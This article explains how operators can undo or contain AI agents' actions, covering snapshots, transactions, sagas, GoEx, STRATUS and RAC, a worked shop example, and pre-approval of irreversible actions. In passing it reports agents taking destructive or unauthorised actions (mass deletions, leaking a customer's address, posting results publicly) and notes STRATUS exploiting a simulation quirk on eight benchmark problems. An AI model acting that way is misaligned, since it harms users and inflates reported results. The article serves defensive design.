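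Version history lets an operator return a database to any moment in the period it covers, such as the second before a bad command. Neon, which supplies databases to Replit, says that when a user previews a checkpoint from three days ago, it creates a branch of the database as it stood then. The user can inspect the branch before deciding whether to restore it.

An agent can also try a change on a copy first, so that someone can compare the copy before and after. A dry run takes less work because the software only reports what a command would do. For Lemkin's database, a dry run could have shown that the agent was about to delete about 2,400 records. But the real data may change between the trial and the real run, and a copy doesn't show how customers will react.

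A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. The agent makes its changes provisionally, and then a check runs, for instance that the number of customers hasn't fallen. If the check passes, the database commits the changes; otherwise it discards them. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to an agent's whole task. A database transaction normally lasts a fraction of a second, but an agent may work for hours, and other users who need the same records may have to wait.

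Compensating actions avoid the wait by letting each step take effect immediately. The operator pairs each step with another that counteracts it, an approach known since 1987 as a saga. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight, working backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. The result may still differ from the starting point, for example if the airline charges a cancellation fee.

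### GoEx: act first, check afterwards

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *GoEX* to build undo into the software that carries out agents' actions. They argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to read the code that will produce it. GoEX therefore lets the agent act, shows the user the outcome, and offers to undo it.

For databases, GoEx gives the user two options. One holds a transaction open until the user approves the result, which guarantees a clean reversal but slows the database. The other has a language model write an undo command for each action, so that other people can keep working. Since the undo command may be wrong, GoEx tests the action and its undo command on a miniature database that the model also wrote.

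The miniature may lack the feature of the real database that would make the undo fail. GoEx also gives the model only the original command and the database's layout. An undo command written from these can't restore deleted rows because it doesn't contain them, so something has to save the rows before they are deleted. Patil and colleagues suggest this for email, where the software could keep a local copy of any message before deleting it.

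For requests to other companies' services, GoEx keeps a table of actions and their known reversals. If an action isn't in the table, the model proposes a reversal, and the software records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once, which is tolerable if the action deleted a chat message but not if it deleted a production database.

When an action can't be reversed, GoEx limits the possible damage instead, for example by letting an agent read email but not send it. The paper presents a design but does not report how often the undo commands work.

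### STRATUS: undo, then try again

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure the benefit of undo. STRATUS is a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes failed repairs. Before each attempt, the software records the system's state and a severity score:

severity = *w*₁ × alerts + *w*₂ × broken service guarantees + *w*₃ × unhealthy machines,

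where the *w*s are weights. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands. If severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the last. Only one agent may change the system at a time. STRATUS rejects commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

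In one of the paper's examples, the agent shuts a service down, installs a faulty version and restarts it. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS restores the original state and severity returns to 15. The paper guarantees that severity, as the other agents see it, never ends up above its starting level. The intermediate steps, including the shutdown, still affect customers.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures.

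| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS with undo and retry | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying without undo solved only one more problem than a single attempt, probably because each failed repair left the system in a worse state for the next. The test was small, with only thirteen problems. If the nine that full STRATUS solved include the three that the version without undo solved, their results differ on six problems, all in favour of undo. A split that one-sided would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Full STRATUS also cost less per solved problem, about $1.27 compared with $4.03.

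A second benchmark, ITBench, provides weaker evidence. STRATUS solved half of the benchmark's 18 problems, compared with 9.2% for ITBench's own agent. But in eight problems it exploited a quirk of the simulation that made the fault disappear when the failed component was restarted. Chen and colleagues concede that restarting may not fix real faults.

The severity score measures whether a service is running, so it can miss damage to data. Deleting 1,206 customer records might trigger no alert and leave every machine healthy. If so, the commit rule would accept the deletion. STRATUS relies on separate rules against destructive commands to prevent this, but its designers acknowledge that those rules may not catch everything. *POLAR* (2026) also objects that people can audit a rollback in STRATUS only after it has run.

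### Keeping recovery outside the model

Few agent systems have any way to roll back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the better-tested designs. In RAC, ordinary software records every tool call in a log outside the model. When a call fails, the software retries it or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and runs the compensating action for each completed step, then reports to the agent what it has undone.

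In the hardest test, an agent must book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking always fails, so the agent must cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs. SagaLLM, an earlier system in which a language model plans the recovery, succeeded in one. An ordinary agent failed all three, even when its instructions explained how to recover. Every system failed every run with the more capable GPT-5.4.

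That result is surprising for a system meant to make recovery predictable. RAC's software determines when to compensate, but in these tests a language model still matched each action to the one that reverses it. Developers can supply these pairs themselves. Perera and colleagues tested that option on other problems but report no result for it on this one. The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain, because they had to repair its published code before it would run. RAC and STRATUS can't be ranked against each other because they were tested on different benchmarks.

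Recovery can also go wrong. In one SagaLLM test, which had no solution and ran without the usual limits, the system kept making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions before giving up. Operators should therefore limit the number of recovery actions as well as ordinary ones.

### A database change, a refund and an email

Suppose an online shop takes a snapshot of its database at noon. At 12:05, an agent that should cancel three orders cancels 300. It then refunds one customer $80 and emails her an explanation that includes another customer's address. Staff stop the agent at 12:10. Since noon, customers have placed 60 new orders, and staff have edited four of the 300 orders after the agent cancelled them.

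The shop should first revoke the agent's credentials so that the agent can't make further changes during the repair. Restoring the whole snapshot would bring back the 300 orders but erase the 60 new ones and the four edits. It would also erase the shop's record of the refund, though the customer would still have the money.

A better method is to load the snapshot as a separate copy and use the agent's log to find the 300 orders. If an order still has exactly the values the agent wrote, software can restore its noon values. That repairs 296 orders, and a person has to decide about the other four.

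The comparison with the snapshot finds records that two people changed, but it can miss decisions based on the agent's mistake. If the warehouse saw that an order was cancelled and sold the item to a new customer, restoring the old order would leave two people expecting the same item. To find such conflicts, the shop also needs to log who read what. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) defines two tasks as conflicting when one changes something that the other reads or changes. *DART* (2026) tackles a related problem by choosing rollback points that preserve work completed later.

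| Effect | What the snapshot restores | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cancelled orders | Their earlier status | Find new stock for items already resold | Late deliveries |
| $80 refund | Only the shop's own records, which would then be wrong | Cancel the refund if it is pending, or ask the customer to pay again | Fees, or a customer who refuses |
| Email | At most the shop's record of sending it | Send a correction and warn the other customer | The recipient knows the address |

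Restoring the agent's own state can also lead it to repeat an action. If the shop returns both the agent and the database to noon and restarts the task, the agent will find an order with no refund and may pay another $80. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that guards against such repeats by logging irreversible effects and checking the log after a restore. The shop must keep this log outside the snapshot, or the restore will erase it. A payment company can also refuse to process two refunds with the same identifier. The identifier should come from the order, because a restarted agent might generate a new one.

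### When to ask first

Rollback cannot make the customer forget the address, and it could not undo the release of the results that OpenAI's research model posted to GitHub. Only a monitor that blocks actions before they happen can prevent harms like these. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds, so even OpenAI's planned checks every 30 minutes would almost certainly have come too late.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether a compensating action can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for those that can't be reversed. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the system's state before any destructive action and asking a person to approve irreversible actions that affect the outside world.

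Sorting actions this way saves a lot of reviewing time. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 900 only read data, 80 make changes the operator can reverse, and 20 make irreversible changes. At a minute each, reviewing every change would take 100 minutes, and reviewing only the irreversible ones would take 20. Approvals also delay the agent. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to respond, a task with four separate approval requests is delayed by 40 minutes. Requesting all four together would cut the delay to about ten minutes, but the agent can only do this if it knows the later actions in advance.

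A review is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *d* is the share of wrong actions the reviewer catches, *L* is the loss that nobody can later recover, and *c* is the cost of the review, including the delay. If 1% of $80 refunds are wrong, none of the money is recoverable and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, each review saves an average of 64 cents. That doesn't justify a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour plus the delay. If one database deletion in 10,000 is wrong and would cost $1 million, a review saves $80. The shop could let small refunds through and require approval for deletions. It would still need a limit on total refunds, because 1,000 wrong ones would cost $80,000.

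Alert fatigue also makes each review less useful. If it lowers *d* from 80% to 10%, the value of checking that deletion falls from $80 to $10.

Some irreversible actions can be delayed instead. The shop could hold outgoing email in a queue for ten minutes, where a monitor or staff member could cancel it. In the example, staff stopped the agent within five minutes of its first mistake, so they could have deleted the email before it was sent. A ten-minute delay hardly matters for a newsletter but would make a login code useless.

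The operator also has to decide how to handle unclassified tools. If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. A blocking monitor should treat such a tool as having side effects and require approval, even though this means more interruptions whenever the operator adds a tool. The approval has to come through a channel that the agent can't use. If Railway had asked for confirmation in a reply to the agent's request, the agent could have confirmed the deletion itself.
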